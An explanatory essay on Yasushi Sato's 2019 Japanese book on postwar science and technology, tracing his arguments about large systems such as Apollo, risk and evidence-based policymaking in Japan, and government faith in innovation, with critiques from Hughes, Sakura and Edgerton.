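# Yasushi Sato's 2019 book on the modern history of science and technology: systems, risk and innovation

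## The book, its author and its readers in Japan

Yasushi Sato's *科学技術の現代史* (*Kagaku gijutsu no gendaishi*) is a short Japanese-language history of science and technology since the Second World War, written for general readers. The title means "A contemporary history of science and technology", and the subtitle is "Systems, risk, innovation". The Tokyo publisher Chuokoron-Shinsha published the book in June 2019.

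Yasushi Sato (佐藤靖), a historian of technology at Niigata University, wrote the book. The National Diet Library and CiNii, the joint catalogue of Japan's university libraries, both enter it under his name, and Niigata University lists him as sole author. Osamu Sakura (佐倉統), a scholar of science and society, did not write it, and cites it as Sato's in the notes to his own *科学とはなにか* (2020) ("What is science?").

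The book is No. 2547 in Chuko Shinsho, the publisher's series of pocket paperbacks, and its list price was 820 yen. No. 2546 is a history of Austria and No. 2548 is a novelist's sketches of old age, which suggests that the series is meant for a broad public. The book has 248 pages, including a five-page bibliography and a six-page chronology, so Sato has more than 200 small pages for over seventy years of history.

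In its catalogue, Chuokoron-Shinsha says that science and technology grew more powerful after 1945, driven by the state and its ample funds, above all in the United States. The internet appeared, genetic manipulation became possible, and the use of nuclear power and satellites spread, while the risks became larger and more complicated. The publisher adds that artificial intelligence and biotechnology have advanced astonishingly fast this century, and that people fear China or private companies may run out of control (暴走, a word also used for runaway vehicles). This summary is sales copy, but it mentions the state in its second sentence, and CiNii's cataloguers read the book in much the same way, listing the history of science and technology policy among its subjects.

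Sato's introduction is titled "Modern science and technology and the state". One of its headings is "The 'Fourth Industrial Revolution' as analogy", which refers to the popular idea that recent advances amount to a new industrial revolution, following those of steam, electricity and the computer. Sato had discussed this idea two years earlier at a research policy conference, in *現代科学技術の特徴の歴史的形成* ("The historical formation of the characteristics of modern science and technology"). He granted that it gives people a wide view of their own time and a certain exhilaration, but found its historical analogy rather rough (Sato 2017). The heading suggests that the book starts from the same complaint. If so, its history is meant to replace the slogan with an account of what has changed since 1945 and whose decisions brought about those changes.

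### From aerospace engineering to history

Sato, born in 1972, studied aerospace engineering, as he recalls in his March 2023 talk *現代科学技術の歴史的構造の我が国における様相の解明* ("Clarifying how the historical structure of modern science and technology appears in Japan"). In April 1994, a month after leaving the University of Tokyo's engineering faculty, he joined the Science and Technology Agency, the government body then responsible for much of Japan's science policy. Over six years he worked in its bureaus for research and development, for nuclear safety, and for science and technology policy.

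Sato moved into history at the University of Pennsylvania. He took a master's degree there in 1999, with a thesis on American communications satellites between 1958 and 1964, and a doctorate in 2005, with a dissertation on engineers in the early American and Japanese space programmes. He then held research and teaching posts in Tokyo. From 2010 to 2017 he was at the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a public body that funds research. Despite its similar name, it is separate from his first employer. He has been a professor at Niigata since April 2017.

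Sato made his name as a historian by writing about NASA. *NASAを築いた人と技術* ("The people and the technology that built NASA") came out in 2007. *NASA*, a history of sixty years of space development, followed in 2014 and was his first volume for Chuko Shinsho. An enlarged edition of the 2007 book appeared in May 2019, one month before the contemporary history. The 2007 book's subtitle refers to the "technical culture" of giant systems, and its emphasis is on culture. Historians use the term "large technological system" for a set of technical parts and the organisations that build and run them, working as a whole. Sato's early articles are about the people in those organisations and their quarrels over how to work.

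His 2007 article on the Shinkansen, the high-speed railway between Tokyo and Osaka, is a good example. Engineers at Japanese National Railways designed the line in the late 1950s and early 1960s knowing little of systems engineering, the formal, centralised method for fitting together the parts of a big project. They thought of a railway as something organic and decentralised. Sato finds that they used part of the method without naming it and otherwise relied on experienced judgement and trust in one another. The line still succeeded. Having studied that case, Sato is unlikely to treat the American way of building systems as the only one, even in a history where America has the leading role.

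Sato had also worked on the subtitle's other two subjects, risk and innovation. In 2017 he published an article about NASA's attitude to probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the separate failures that could lead to it. With Tateo Arimoto, his most frequent co-author, he also wrote a series of papers on scientific advice to governments, including one on Japan five years after the Fukushima nuclear accident. His work relates to innovation less directly, through research funding. It covers competitive grants, peer review, the indirect costs that universities charge, and reform at the US National Institutes of Health. Sato's research profile, *現代社会における科学技術やそのリスクをどう捉えるか* ("How to think about science and technology and their risks in today's society"), lists the keywords systems, risk, innovation, data and EBPM. EBPM stands for evidence-based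 policymaking, which means choosing public policies based on data and research findings about what works. It has been his main subject since the book.

Sato is one of the few historians of science who have helped to run the policies they write about. In the profile, he mentions his years at the agency alongside his interest in administrative questions. He wrote two chapters for the first volume of a large history of Japanese science and technology, Yoshioka, Suzuki and colleagues' *［新通史］日本の科学技術第１巻* (2011). One describes how the government merged the agency with the Ministry of Education, and the other follows the country's basic law on science and technology and the first three national plans made under it. His background is clearly useful for a history of the state's part in research, but it may also tilt the story towards what ministries fund.

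### What *kagaku gijutsu* means

The title begins with *kagaku gijutsu* (科学技術), which combines *kagaku* (science) and *gijutsu* (technology). The second heading in Sato's introduction is "What is *kagaku gijutsu*?". Japanese normally writes the two terms as one word, with no "and" or punctuation between them, so English translators have to add the "and".

Not everyone in Japan likes the compound *kagaku gijutsu*. The historian of science Yoichiro Murakami, in *科学・技術と未来社会* ("Science, technology and the society of the future"), a lecture to a symposium of the railway company JR East, says he makes a habit of putting a raised dot between its two halves. He does so because technology, in his account, is as old as human culture and includes farming, fishing and forestry, while science began separately. He points out that the name of the Science and Technology Agency had no dot and that the basic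 law of 1995 has none either. Hideaki Shiroyama, in *科学技術社会における人文・社会科学的アプローチの重要性* ("The importance of humanities and social science approaches in a society of science and technology"), the keynote at the symposium where Sato gave his 2023 talk, distinguishes the two by function. He describes technology as a means to some purpose in society, and science as a body of knowledge about natural things and how they interact. In the narrow sense, he adds, *kagaku gijutsu* is technology based on science.

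The narrow sense of *kagaku gijutsu* affects what a history has to cover. It hardly includes rice terraces and carpentry, but it plainly includes reactors, satellites and gene splicing. These are expensive, and somebody had to fund them for decades before they worked. In his research profile, Sato argues that history helps in judging where science and technology are going because governments and companies built today's science and technology with many years of funding, and their influence shaped it. A historian of *kagaku gijutsu* therefore has to ask who paid and what they wanted, and for the first decades after 1945 the funder was very often a government. Murakami's examples of the undotted word, an agency and a statute, also show the connection with government, since the Japanese state writes the word this way when naming something it administers.

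A fair objection is that the choice of term settles the question in advance. A historian who starts from *kagaku gijutsu* in the narrow sense will find the state nearly everywhere, because the term refers to the kind of work that states finance. A history of technology based on the term with Murakami's dot would give more room to trades that no ministry founded. But the objection concerns the book's scope more than its truth, and Sato's formula does name companies alongside governments.

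The state in question is almost certainly the United States. Sato said in 2023 that anyone who thinks about postwar science and technology has to give great weight to the American situation. The prefectural libraries of Hokkaido, Aomori, Iwate and Miyagi all shelve his general history of modern science and technology with books about America. They class it at 402.53, and in the Japanese decimal system 402 stands for the history of science and the 53 after the point for the United States.

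### Six currents since 1945

The 2023 talk also has the most compact statement of how Sato divides up the period. The Hitachi Foundation, which had given him a research grant, held the symposium, and Sato's slides for the talk (2023) name six currents between the war and the 2010s:

1. Early Cold War: systems become huge and complex, with nuclear power, space flight and computers at the centre.
2. Around 1970: détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a decline in the authority of scientists and engineers.
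3. From the late 1970s: hopes that science and technology will make national industry more competitive.
4. From the last years of the Cold War: globalisation and a preference for networks.
5. After the Cold War: science and technology become part of the ordinary fabric of society, which tries to manage their risks.
6. From the 2000s: a sense of crisis in the advanced countries, and a faith in innovation, that is, in turning new knowledge or technology into economic value.

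Sato gave the talk nearly four years after the book came out, so the list is a guide to how he sees the period rather than a table of contents for the book. He sorts the changes by whether they mainly concern war and diplomacy, society and domestic politics, or the economy and industry. His wording also reveals some of his opinions. His word for "faith" in the sixth current is 信奉, which means devotion to a creed, and an official strategy paper would hardly use it to describe its own policy.

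Sato mostly says when each current began but not when it ended. Governments kept building large systems after détente arrived, and the late-1970s hope of industrial advantage plainly continued into the faith in innovation thirty years later. The currents are therefore better understood as layers than as successive periods. The scheme also stops short of the present, since by 2023 Sato thought that the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had opened a new phase, and he called the situation chaotic.

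### Readers

Web searches turn up no newspaper or journal reviews of the book. The little evidence of how it was received in Japan is indirect: library holdings, an interview, a citation, and invitations the author received afterwards.

CiNii lists 336 libraries with a copy. That is a large number for an academic's book, but less remarkable for a cheap paperback in a well-known series, which some libraries may collect routinely. Students across the country can find the book, though library holdings don't measure how many have read it.

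The ten-page interview appeared in December 2019, six months after the book, in issue 31 of the periodical *くらしと協同* ("Living and cooperation"). Its title begins "Our daily lives and science and technology", and the rest refers to how they developed and how people's ways of facing them changed. This is close to the subject of the book, but the magazine presented it as a matter of everyday life and did not mention the state in the title.

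Sakura's citation is better evidence of the book's standing among scholars. The fourth chapter of *科学とはなにか*, a book largely about experts and the public, runs from the nineteenth century through the German universities, the two world wars and the atomic bomb. At page 114 it reaches the United States after 1945 and the military-industrial complex, the lasting alliance of armed forces and weapons firms that paid for much Cold War research. Sakura uses a form of the phrase that includes the universities. His only reference for this is Sato's book as a whole, without page numbers. A few pages later, on the space race and NASA's decline, he cites other authors, although Sato had by then published two books on NASA. This is only one note, but it dates from the year after publication, and in it Sakura chose Sato's book as the source for Japanese readers on how America organised its research.

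Editors continued to ask Sato for a long historical perspective. In 2021 he wrote for the newsletter of a systems-innovation centre and contributed a chapter on the history of science and technology to a textbook on the sociology of science. In January 2022 he introduced a special issue on the possibilities of contemporary history in *Historia Scientiarum*, the English-language journal of Japan's history of science society. In August 2025 a journal of applied physics published his article on the present state and prospects of Japanese science and technology, as seen from their history. These publications are signs of demand for Sato and his approach, but only indirect evidence of how the 2019 book was received. They also suggest that his readers include a fair number of engineers and physicists, who work inside the systems he describes.

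## Systems: from centrally run projects to open networks

The "systems" in Sato's subtitle originated in the Second World War. He outlined their history before the book, in his 2017 conference paper, and after it, in his 2023 talk. The two outlines agree well enough to show the argument he had in mind, but not how the chapters present it.

By 1945 governments had spent enormous sums on military research, which had produced the atomic bomb, the ballistic missile, the electronic computer and antibiotics. Sato points out that peace could have ended this spending by removing the urgent military demand. But the Cold War began almost at once, and the United States put its resources into the fields that bore most directly on military strength and national prestige: nuclear power, space and computers. The US government also funded work that was less obviously useful. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who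 had directed America's wartime research, urged the president to support basic science for its wide future uses, and in 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation for that purpose.

Sato described the big projects of the early Cold War in 2023 as centrally organised, with the armed forces or NASA at the top. He puts the military-industrial complex at the core of this organisation. President Eisenhower made that phrase famous in January 1961, when he warned that the armed forces and their suppliers, who shared an interest in high military spending, might gain too much political influence. Sato treats the complex mainly as a way of producing advanced technology. The military decided what it needed and paid for it, and contractors did much of the work. Since a missile has only one possible customer, it is hard to see who else could have directed its development.

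This arrangement began to loosen around 1970. Détente made it less urgent, and computers became smaller. Personal computers gradually spread, and people began to connect them. Sato dates the weakening of experts' authority to the same years. He describes the 1986 accidents at the Chernobyl nuclear power station and aboard the space shuttle *Challenger* as ほころび, a seam coming undone. The giant systems of the Cold War were fraying before it ended. Afterwards, information technology and globalisation allowed universities and companies to work together across borders. In 2023 Sato described open research by international networks of many different participants as the mainstream.

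### What counts as a system

Sato uses the term 巨大技術システム, "giant technological system", without defining it in the paper or the talk. It is fairly clear from his examples that he means a very large and expensive set of machines, like the Apollo spacecraft, built for a set purpose under one central authority. He contrasts this with "network type" technology.

The American historian Thomas Hughes used the word "system" more widely. According to Joerges (1999), social scientists took little interest in large technical systems until the early 1980s, when a few scholars, including Hughes and the sociologist Renate Mayntz, opened up the field. Hughes was reacting against an older kind of history. In a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering as a Social Enterprise* (1991), he criticised scholars who had written about machines while virtually ignoring everything that was not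 technical or scientific.

Hughes defined a system by how its components interact. In a passage reproduced on STS Infrastructures, a website on the social study of technology, he says that the components work together towards a common goal and that removing or altering one changes the others. As The New Atlantis (2015) explains, he counted not only physical devices as components but also organisations, "legislative artifacts" and even natural resources. An electricity supply, for example, includes turbines and cables, but also the company that owns them, the law that limits its prices and the coal it burns. If the legislature changes the law, the company may build a different kind of power station. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes Hughes's systems as networks of people and devices that work together like the parts of one huge machine, so the customers who switch on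 the lights arguably belong to the system too.

On this wider definition an international research network is also a system, so Sato describes a change in who controls systems rather than a move away from them. Hughes's cases also make the earlier, centrally run projects look less centralised. *Designing and managing large technologies* (Understanding Society, 2017) quotes his account of SAGE, the American air defence project that showed how a digital computer could process information in real time for military command. Committees from several disciplines, summer study groups, laboratories, government agencies and private corporations helped to create it. SAGE was centralised in its funding and purpose, but many institutions shared the work. Centrally run projects and open networks therefore differ mostly in who set the goal and who could refuse it.

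### Apollo

Apollo is Sato's standard example of a giant system, and the one he has studied most closely. By the late 1960s NASA had 11 major field centres and more than 30,000 employees, according to *Yasushi Sato, NASA and Its Engineering Cultures*, a review of his 2007 book in the journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*. The centres divided the Moon programme between them. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston managed the spacecraft, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the rockets, Goddard in Maryland developed the tracking network, and Kennedy in Florida carried out the launches. The centres were nearly autonomous but depended on one another's work. For example, if Houston let the spacecraft grow heavier, Marshall needed a more powerful rocket.

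NASA headquarters responded to this problem with systems engineering. Engineers using this approach generally start from what the whole mission must do and work out what each part must contribute, such as the thrust a stage must produce or the weight a cabin must not exceed. They write down exactly how neighbouring parts must fit together. After that, nobody may change a part without a formal check of how the change would affect the others. Tests and reviews show whether each part meets its specification, and managers track the whole programme against a common timetable.

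NASA's *The Saturn Management Concept* describes how the agency ran the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, from a programme office that dated from 1963. The office had a control centre with a master schedule, a management matrix and charts that used the same symbols as those in the other control centres. It also used PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which came from the US Navy's Polaris missile programme. In PERT, planners break a project into tasks, mark which tasks must wait for others, and estimate how long each will take. In the original version, they made an optimistic guess *a*, a most likely guess *m* and a pessimistic guess *b*, and combined them as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest determines the length of the project. If an engine takes six weeks to build, its test stand takes four weeks to build at the same time, and the test takes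 three more, the project will take nine weeks. It will still take nine if the stand is a week late, but ten if the engine is.

Charts like these let a manager in Washington follow progress in Alabama without knowing anybody there. This was their great advantage, but many engineers disliked it. According to the review, Sato found that the centres had their own local engineering cultures, which were generally incompatible with the "formalizing and depersonalizing nature of systems ...", and that their engineers did not accept it easily.

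Marshall is the best-known case. Its director, Wernher von Braun, and many of its senior engineers had built rockets together in wartime Germany. Sato (2005), in the *Technology and Culture* article *Local Engineering and Systems Engineering*, treats the years from 1960 to 1966 at Marshall as a "cultural conflict" between the two approaches in the title. Von Braun's way of organising people is central to this conflict. People who have worked together for twenty years can settle a lot by talking, and may well see a formal procedure as a poor substitute.

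Late in 1963 George Mueller, the new head of manned space flight at NASA headquarters, decided that the Saturn V should fly with all its stages working from the first launch. Marshall's engineers had expected to show that the first stage worked before adding live upper stages, as they had with earlier rockets. Von Braun at first thought Mueller's plan was reckless, but he went along with it, and the rocket flew successfully in November 1967.

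It is less clear how typical Marshall was. NASA's own ASK Magazine (2013) presents it as the exception, saying its team "eschewed" systems engineering while the other field centres developed it to make sure people communicated properly. Sato finds resistance at the centres more generally. Both accounts may be right, since a centre could develop systems engineering while many of its engineers resented it.

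This difference affects how much credit the method deserves. In *Social and Technical Issues of Spaceflight*, the historian Stephen Johnson calls Apollo arguably the largest development programme ever undertaken and notes that many observers attributed its success partly to management. He writes that a primary reason European governments and companies got involved in space programmes was to learn how the Americans had organised it. Their own joint rocket organisation, ELDO, failed for years until they dissolved it and started again. But if Sato is right, the management the Europeans admired was only part of the reason Apollo succeeded. The programme also depended on engineers who kept their local habits, which visitors could not learn from a manual. Sato's research on NASA therefore complicates his broader history, because central managers evidently had less control over the workshops than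 their formal authority implied.

### Did central control give way?

American budgets partly support the claim that this shift took place. Using White House figures, Sato shows that research and development's share of federal spending has gradually fallen since the late 1960s. Within the civilian part, spending has shifted from space and nuclear power towards health and the environment. He attributes these changes to politics, as economic and industrial problems became more important and enormously expensive weapons and rockets became relatively less so. Private companies took on a larger part of the country's research.

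In dollars, however, the federal research budget kept growing, and it has exceeded $100 billion a year since 2003, though inflation accounts for some of the rise. It grew in bursts. The Soviet satellite Sputnik set off one in the late 1950s, President Reagan's military programmes, including his plan for a defence against missiles, produced another in the 1980s, and a third followed the attacks of September 2001. The last two came well after the supposed turn of 1970 and were largely military. The lean periods, around 1970, in the 1990s and in the 2010s, also had political causes, so federal support seems to have risen and fallen with politics rather than steadily declined.

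Open networks owe a lot to centrally run projects. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet and another of Hughes's cases, was a Pentagon project whose first link began working in 1969. The Apollo programme, for its guidance computer, and the Minuteman missile programme were among the first large buyers of integrated circuits, the chips that later made personal computers possible. The smaller computers that Sato gives as a reason for decentralisation were therefore partly a result of central funding.

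In 2017 Sato wrote that the state's influence over the direction of science and technology had been large throughout, because companies are reluctant to pay for basic research that may never earn anything. By 2022 he was arguing that the foundations of government control had been fundamentally undermined. The two statements are compatible if influence is different from control. A government that gives grants to thousands of laboratories affects what they study, but it can't direct them as NASA directed Apollo. On that reading, the state kept its influence, while central command stopped being the normal way to organise advanced research and survived for the jobs that still need it. Some projects combine features of centrally run projects and networks. The International Space Station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, are single enormous machines that many governments build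 together.

### An American story in Japan

America is a good place to start because of its importance, which Sato only asserts in his 2023 talk but explains in his 2017 paper: the United States led one side in the Cold War and did most to keep state investment in research going once the fighting stopped. Europe's eagerness to learn from Apollo's management is another good reason to start there, since it shows that American methods influenced people far beyond America.

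The American approach was influential, but it may not have been typical. *Mastering a New Role* (1993), a National Academies report on American technology policy, lists the features that most distinguished the United States from other industrial countries after 1945. The first is the federal government's habit of mobilising technical resources for particular national missions, such as security and space exploration. This is nearly the same as Sato's first stage. If it made the United States unusual, other countries may have had no such stage, or a different one.

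Sato's own studies of Japan also suggest that the American model of systems engineering has limits. He found that the Shinkansen engineers managed with little formal systems engineering. The military contributed to Japan's railways through people rather than orders. According to the abstract of another of his 2007 articles, on Niigata University's list of his work, former navy engineers under Tadashi Matsudaira brought a more practical and creative style of research to the national railways after the war. In computing, he has studied NTT, then the public telephone corporation, which developed a large computer called DIPS-1 with a circle of closely tied suppliers. The project was state-led, but its sponsor was a telephone operator rather than the military. In 2005 Sato gave a conference talk called "Where Systems Engineering Does Not Work".

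Sato's dates also fit Japan awkwardly. He has the giant systems losing ground from about 1970, but Japan was still building up its own. According to a summary of the government's 2025 science white paper by JST, the research funder where Sato once worked, Japan strengthened its domestic nuclear and space technology in the 1980s, and decided to join the projects that became the space station and ITER. More recently the government has concentrated money on chosen fields. *Japanese Science Policies and Their Impacts on Scientific Research* (2025), a review critical of this policy, describes a shift towards top-down, competitive funding. Competitive grants involve far less control than a military command, but they don't suggest that the state is giving up control of research.

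Sato set out to examine how far the pattern holds in Japan, as the title of his 2023 talk indicates, and two foundations gave him grants for this work. He later narrowed the Japanese part to risk assessment and evidence-based policymaking, largely setting aside the history of organisation. He chose to begin with something more limited because of the confused new phase he saw after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine.

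The state has since taken a more prominent role again. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Takaichi is right to call for a 'new technology-driven nation'* reports that the American security strategy of 2025 gives priority to Golden Dome, a missile defence programme, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has put investment in science and technology at the centre of her economic and security strategy. Golden Dome closely resembles the projects that Sato places in the early Cold War. Takaichi's policy is harder to classify, because a government can spend heavily on research and still let universities and companies organise the work among themselves.

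## Risk and innovation: why technology is trusted and what it is wanted for

In his 2023 talk, Sato described three foundations of science and technology that had shifted since the war: organisation, people's reasons for trusting them, and people's reasons for wanting them. The last two closely match "risk" and "innovation" in the book's subtitle, so the talk is probably a fair guide to what he meant by those words in 2019.

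In the early Cold War, Sato says, people trusted science because they trusted scientists. That trust weakened as the public learned that experts were often unsure and that their work could do harm. After the Cold War, governments in the advanced countries looked for other grounds for trust. They estimated risks from data and asked for evidence before choosing policies, and explaining the risks and the evidence to the public became important.

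Evidence can't simply replace authority, however, as Sato had recognised before he wrote the book. In a 2011 article with Arimoto, whose abstract appears in Niigata University's list of his work, he wrote that governments use scientific expertise because society trusts it to be neutral and objective, and that this trust "is not secured automatically". His examples were the Bush administration, which critics accused of mishandling scientific advice, and the then-recent damage to the reputation of climate science. Most people cannot check a risk estimate themselves, so they still have to trust whoever made it, but they gain a procedure that other experts can inspect.

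### Risk and uncertainty

Sato mentions risk and uncertainty together in the talk, but they pose different problems for a government. *科学技術とリスク* ("Science, technology and risk"), a chapter on engineering ethics, defines risk as the possibility of an unwanted, harmful event and measures it by combining the event's probability with its severity. This doesn't work when nobody can estimate the probability, and economists often call that situation uncertainty instead, a distinction that comes from the American economist Frank Knight.

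Suppose a reactor has three backup cooling systems, each of which fails once in every hundred times it is needed, and the operators need them once in ten years. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million (100 × 100 × 100), or once in ten million years. Engineers can calculate this risk and reduce it by adding a fourth system. Now suppose a very high flood would knock out the normal cooling and all the backups at once. This is uncertainty rather than risk, because geologists have found only a few traces of such floods and cannot say whether they come every hundred years or every ten thousand. Even if they come only every ten thousand years, a flood is a thousand times more likely than the triple failure, so the calculation leaves out nearly all of the danger. Something like this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, when a tsunami disabled most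 of the plant's emergency generators.

A good estimate does not settle what to do, either. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg made this point about reactors in 1972, according to a 2015 book review by the physician Tomohiko Sato (a different Sato). Scientists agreed that the chance of every safety system failing was extremely low. They disagreed about whether they could therefore rule out an accident, or whether the damage would be so terrible that society had to prepare for one anyway. Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for such questions, which people can put to science but science alone cannot answer. If he was right, risk assessment can only partly replace authority.

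Official assurances also seem to have lasted longer in Japan's nuclear industry than Sato's mainly American dates would imply. Honda (2016), in *Autonomy of the Techno-public*, blames the Fukushima disaster on a "Safety Dogma", the belief that Japanese nuclear plants would never have an accident. Some scientists had pointed out the risks when the industry began, but policy did not reflect their fears. Japan had a long-standing anti-nuclear movement, so not everyone believed the dogma, but within the industry the authority of experts evidently survived for decades after it had begun to weaken elsewhere.

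### Evidence in twelve fields of policy

In later research, Sato examines how Japanese ministries use evidence in practice. The government made evidence-based policymaking (EBPM) a general policy in 2017. By the 2018 financial year each ministry had a senior official in charge of it, and in 2022 a Cabinet Secretariat office issued a guidebook. Officials have since put much work into "logic models", diagrams of how a measure should lead to its intended effect.

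Sato worked on the study with Keiko Matsuo and Noeru Kikuchi of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. They compared the fields by looking at the science-policy interface (SPI), the organisations and processes that carry scientific knowledge into public decisions. As Sato, Matsuo and Kikuchi (2022) explain in *科学－政策インターフェースの観点からみたEBPMの考察* ("EBPM from the standpoint of the science-policy interface"), they took their scheme from Peter Gluckman, president of the International Science Council, and his co-authors. It has four functions:

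1. Generating: researchers produce knowledge to the standards of their own disciplines.
2. Integrating: specialists combine knowledge from different disciplines and turn it into evidence on a particular policy question.
3. Brokering: intermediaries carry information between the parties and help them towards a solution.
4. Communicating: experts and officials explain the evidence to different audiences, inside and outside government.

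Five of the twelve fields listed in Sato's slides deal with risk: climate change, chemicals, infectious disease, earthquakes and nuclear power. The other seven are health, school education, infrastructure, energy, population, public finance and banking, and science, technology and innovation policy. By October 2023 the team had interviewed about 60 people and held three workshops, according to Sato, Matsuo and Kikuchi (2023), *EBPMに関わる課題の全体的構造* ("The overall structure of the problems of EBPM").

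Sato named four problems in the talk. The first is collecting data from many organisations. Climate and earthquake researchers have long pooled local measurements, but in 2020 legal and technical obstacles slowed the collection of Covid data held by Japan's public health centres. The second is combining different kinds of evidence, which is difficult when mathematical models give different answers and it is hard to tell which is right. Climate scientists handle this by comparing their models in an international project.

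The third problem is how to make decisions with incomplete evidence. It is perhaps the hardest, because evidence is usually incomplete. Chemicals regulators have the most developed answer. Japan passed its law on the control of chemicals in 1973, and its officials have since worked with other countries on detailed methods for assessing a substance from limited evidence. Assessors fill the gaps with assumptions and with software that predicts toxicity from a molecule's structure, and experts then weigh all the available information transparently. The parties have gradually come to agree on these steps, so regulators can act while acknowledging what remains uncertain.

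The fourth problem is communication. Data analysis easily becomes opaque to outsiders, and Sato thinks the public will accept policies only if governments talk to them about those policies. The recent history of climate science supports him. In 2009 hackers released climate researchers' emails, and critics accused the researchers of fabricating data. Unlike Cold War experts, who had relied on seeming certain, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, tried to regain trust partly by making clearer where it was uncertain and how it dealt with uncertainty.

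The list of problems is only a way of sorting what the interviewees said. It had three items in 2022, four in the talk and six by October 2023. The finding that the risk fields were ahead of the others in dealing with these problems is more reliable. It fits Sato's history, in which governments turned to evidence largely because the public had become aware of risk.

In the talk, Sato said he was working towards publishing a book in March 2024. This is evidently Sato, Matsuo and Kikuchi (2024), *EBPMの組織とプロセス* ("The organisation and processes of EBPM"), which the University of Tokyo Press published a month later. The three edited it and wrote the opening chapter, on the science-policy interface, and specialists wrote about their own fields.

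Economists and policy scholars disagree about how much of this should count as EBPM. Yoichi Sekizawa, of the government's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, uses the term strictly. His *EBPM（エビデンスに基づく政策形成）入門* ("An introduction to EBPM", 2026) defines it as testing as rigorously as possible whether a measure works and then acting on the result. He argues that Japan has drifted away from this since about 2016 by concentrating on data systems and logic models. Sato and colleagues prefer a broad definition of evidence that includes statistics, interviews and forecasts, because officials in all twelve fields seldom have proof of cause and effect.

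The broad definition suits a survey of what ministries do, but it makes EBPM easy to claim, since almost any ministry can produce a forecast. Sato and colleagues themselves warn that modellers can get different results by changing their assumptions, which has made it easier to manufacture support for a position somebody already holds. They call this "policy-based evidence making". This is a problem for the idea that evidence now sustains trust in science and technology, because evidence made to order would deserve less trust than an honest expert's opinion. Sekizawa's strict tests are harder to manipulate, but nobody can run a controlled trial of a nuclear accident, and governments will often have to rely on models in the risk fields.

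### Experts and residents after Fukushima

Deguchi (2024), in *EBPMの射程* ("The scope of EBPM"), objects that EBPM pays little attention to building places for public dialogue. Osamu Sakura had earlier considered the public's part in such decisions because of the Fukushima accident. In Sakura (2016), *優先順位を間違えたSTS* ("STS got its priorities wrong"), he criticises colleagues in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and society affect each other, for prioritising attacks on radiation experts. He accepts that scholars should challenge paternalistic experts in ordinary times, but argues that in a crisis heavy criticism also discredits sound knowledge and confuses people about the danger to their health. He therefore calls for a "two-front war" against anti-intellectualism and expert paternalism. In his 2020 book, Sakura cites resident-led attempts to manage radiation risk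 in Iwaki, in Fukushima prefecture, and Kashiwa, near Tokyo.

Sato and Sakura agree that experts have to earn trust and that society still needs them, but they differ over when the public should be involved. Sato wants experts and the public to create policy together, though in his slides he puts this under communication and has experts join the conversation "where necessary". Sakura thinks residents can be involved earlier, by helping to produce the evidence, for example by measuring radiation in their own towns.

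The historian Togo Tsukahara makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sakura's. *Japanese STS and Science Criticism* (Tsukahara, 2018) argues that the mainstream of the field now aims to mediate between science and society instead of criticising science, and has become too accommodating towards politics and business. Sakura and Tsukahara may have different colleagues in mind. But Tsukahara's complaint also applies to Sato's scheme. All four functions help knowledge flow smoothly into policy, and none gives anyone the job of objecting, though Japan's nuclear industry needed more people to do so.

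### What governments wanted

The purposes of science and technology also changed. Military strength and prestige came first in the early Cold War. From the late 1970s, Sato says, economic competition from Japan and other countries led the American government to look to science and technology to make its industry more competitive. He gives its pro-patent policy as an example.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 is an obvious case, though Sato does not name a law in the talk. Before the Act, the federal government usually kept the rights to inventions it funded, and many went unused. A company had little reason to spend years developing a drug or device that its rivals could then copy. The Act allowed universities and small firms to own and license federally funded inventions, and a company with an exclusive licence could hope to recover its costs. In 1982 Congress also created a single court for patent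 appeals, which proved more favourable to patent holders. The government still paid for much of the research, but patent owners decided what to do with the results.

Military demand continued, and competitiveness was an additional reason to fund research. It appealed to voters who cared more about jobs in car factories than about Moon landings.

In the 2000s, Sato says, the advanced countries began to pursue innovation above all else, partly in response to the rise of emerging economies. This aim was vaguer than competitiveness, because a government can check market shares to see whether its industries are losing to a rival, but it is much harder to tell when a country has enough innovation. The word has since entered the names of official plans. Japan's first five national plans were for "science and technology", while the seventh, which began in April 2026, is for "science, technology and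 innovation", as the education ministry's evaluation committee (2026) notes in its final report on a programme to base that policy on evidence.

That programme began in 2011 and ran for fifteen years. In 2022, Sato and colleagues wrote that discussion of which evidence to apply to which question in innovation policy had barely begun. Governments had thus committed themselves to innovation long before they knew how to tell whether their policies produced it. This supports Sato's description of the commitment as a "faith".

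### Edgerton's objection

The British historian David Edgerton thinks most histories of technology share this faith. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that historians concentrate on when a technology first appeared and neglect what people went on to use. One of his examples is the X-43A, an experimental NASA aircraft that made news around the world in 2004 by flying at about seven times the speed of sound for ten seconds. A B-52 bomber built in the 1950s carried it into the air, and pilots had flown almost as fast in the 1960s. He also argues that the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V2 rocket did.

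Edgerton argues that wide use does not prove a technology's importance either, and that historians should compare it with the best alternative. He cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who compared American railways with canals and wagons and calculated that railways had raised the country's output in 1890 by less than 5 per cent. The economy was growing so fast that it would have reached the same level without railways a year or two later. Edgerton suspects that, by this test, rockets and atomic power may well have made the world poorer.

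The objection seems to fit Sato well. His account of the early Cold War centres on nuclear power, space flight and computers, which are all on the standard list of technologies that Edgerton distrusts. Edgerton adds that histories of innovation cover only the few places where it is concentrated, and Sato's history is mainly American. But the two agree about slogans. Sato criticises talk of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", and Edgerton found a writer who was already announcing one in 1948, citing atomic energy and supersonic flight as signs of it.

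Sato has a good reply on innovation itself, which is that he can describe what governments believed without believing it himself. Edgerton maintains that the most innovative countries of the twentieth century were not the fastest growing. If so, the governments' belief in innovation was probably mistaken, but they still held it and spent public money because of it, and a historian of policy has to explain why. Sato calls this belief a faith, which suggests that he keeps some distance from it.

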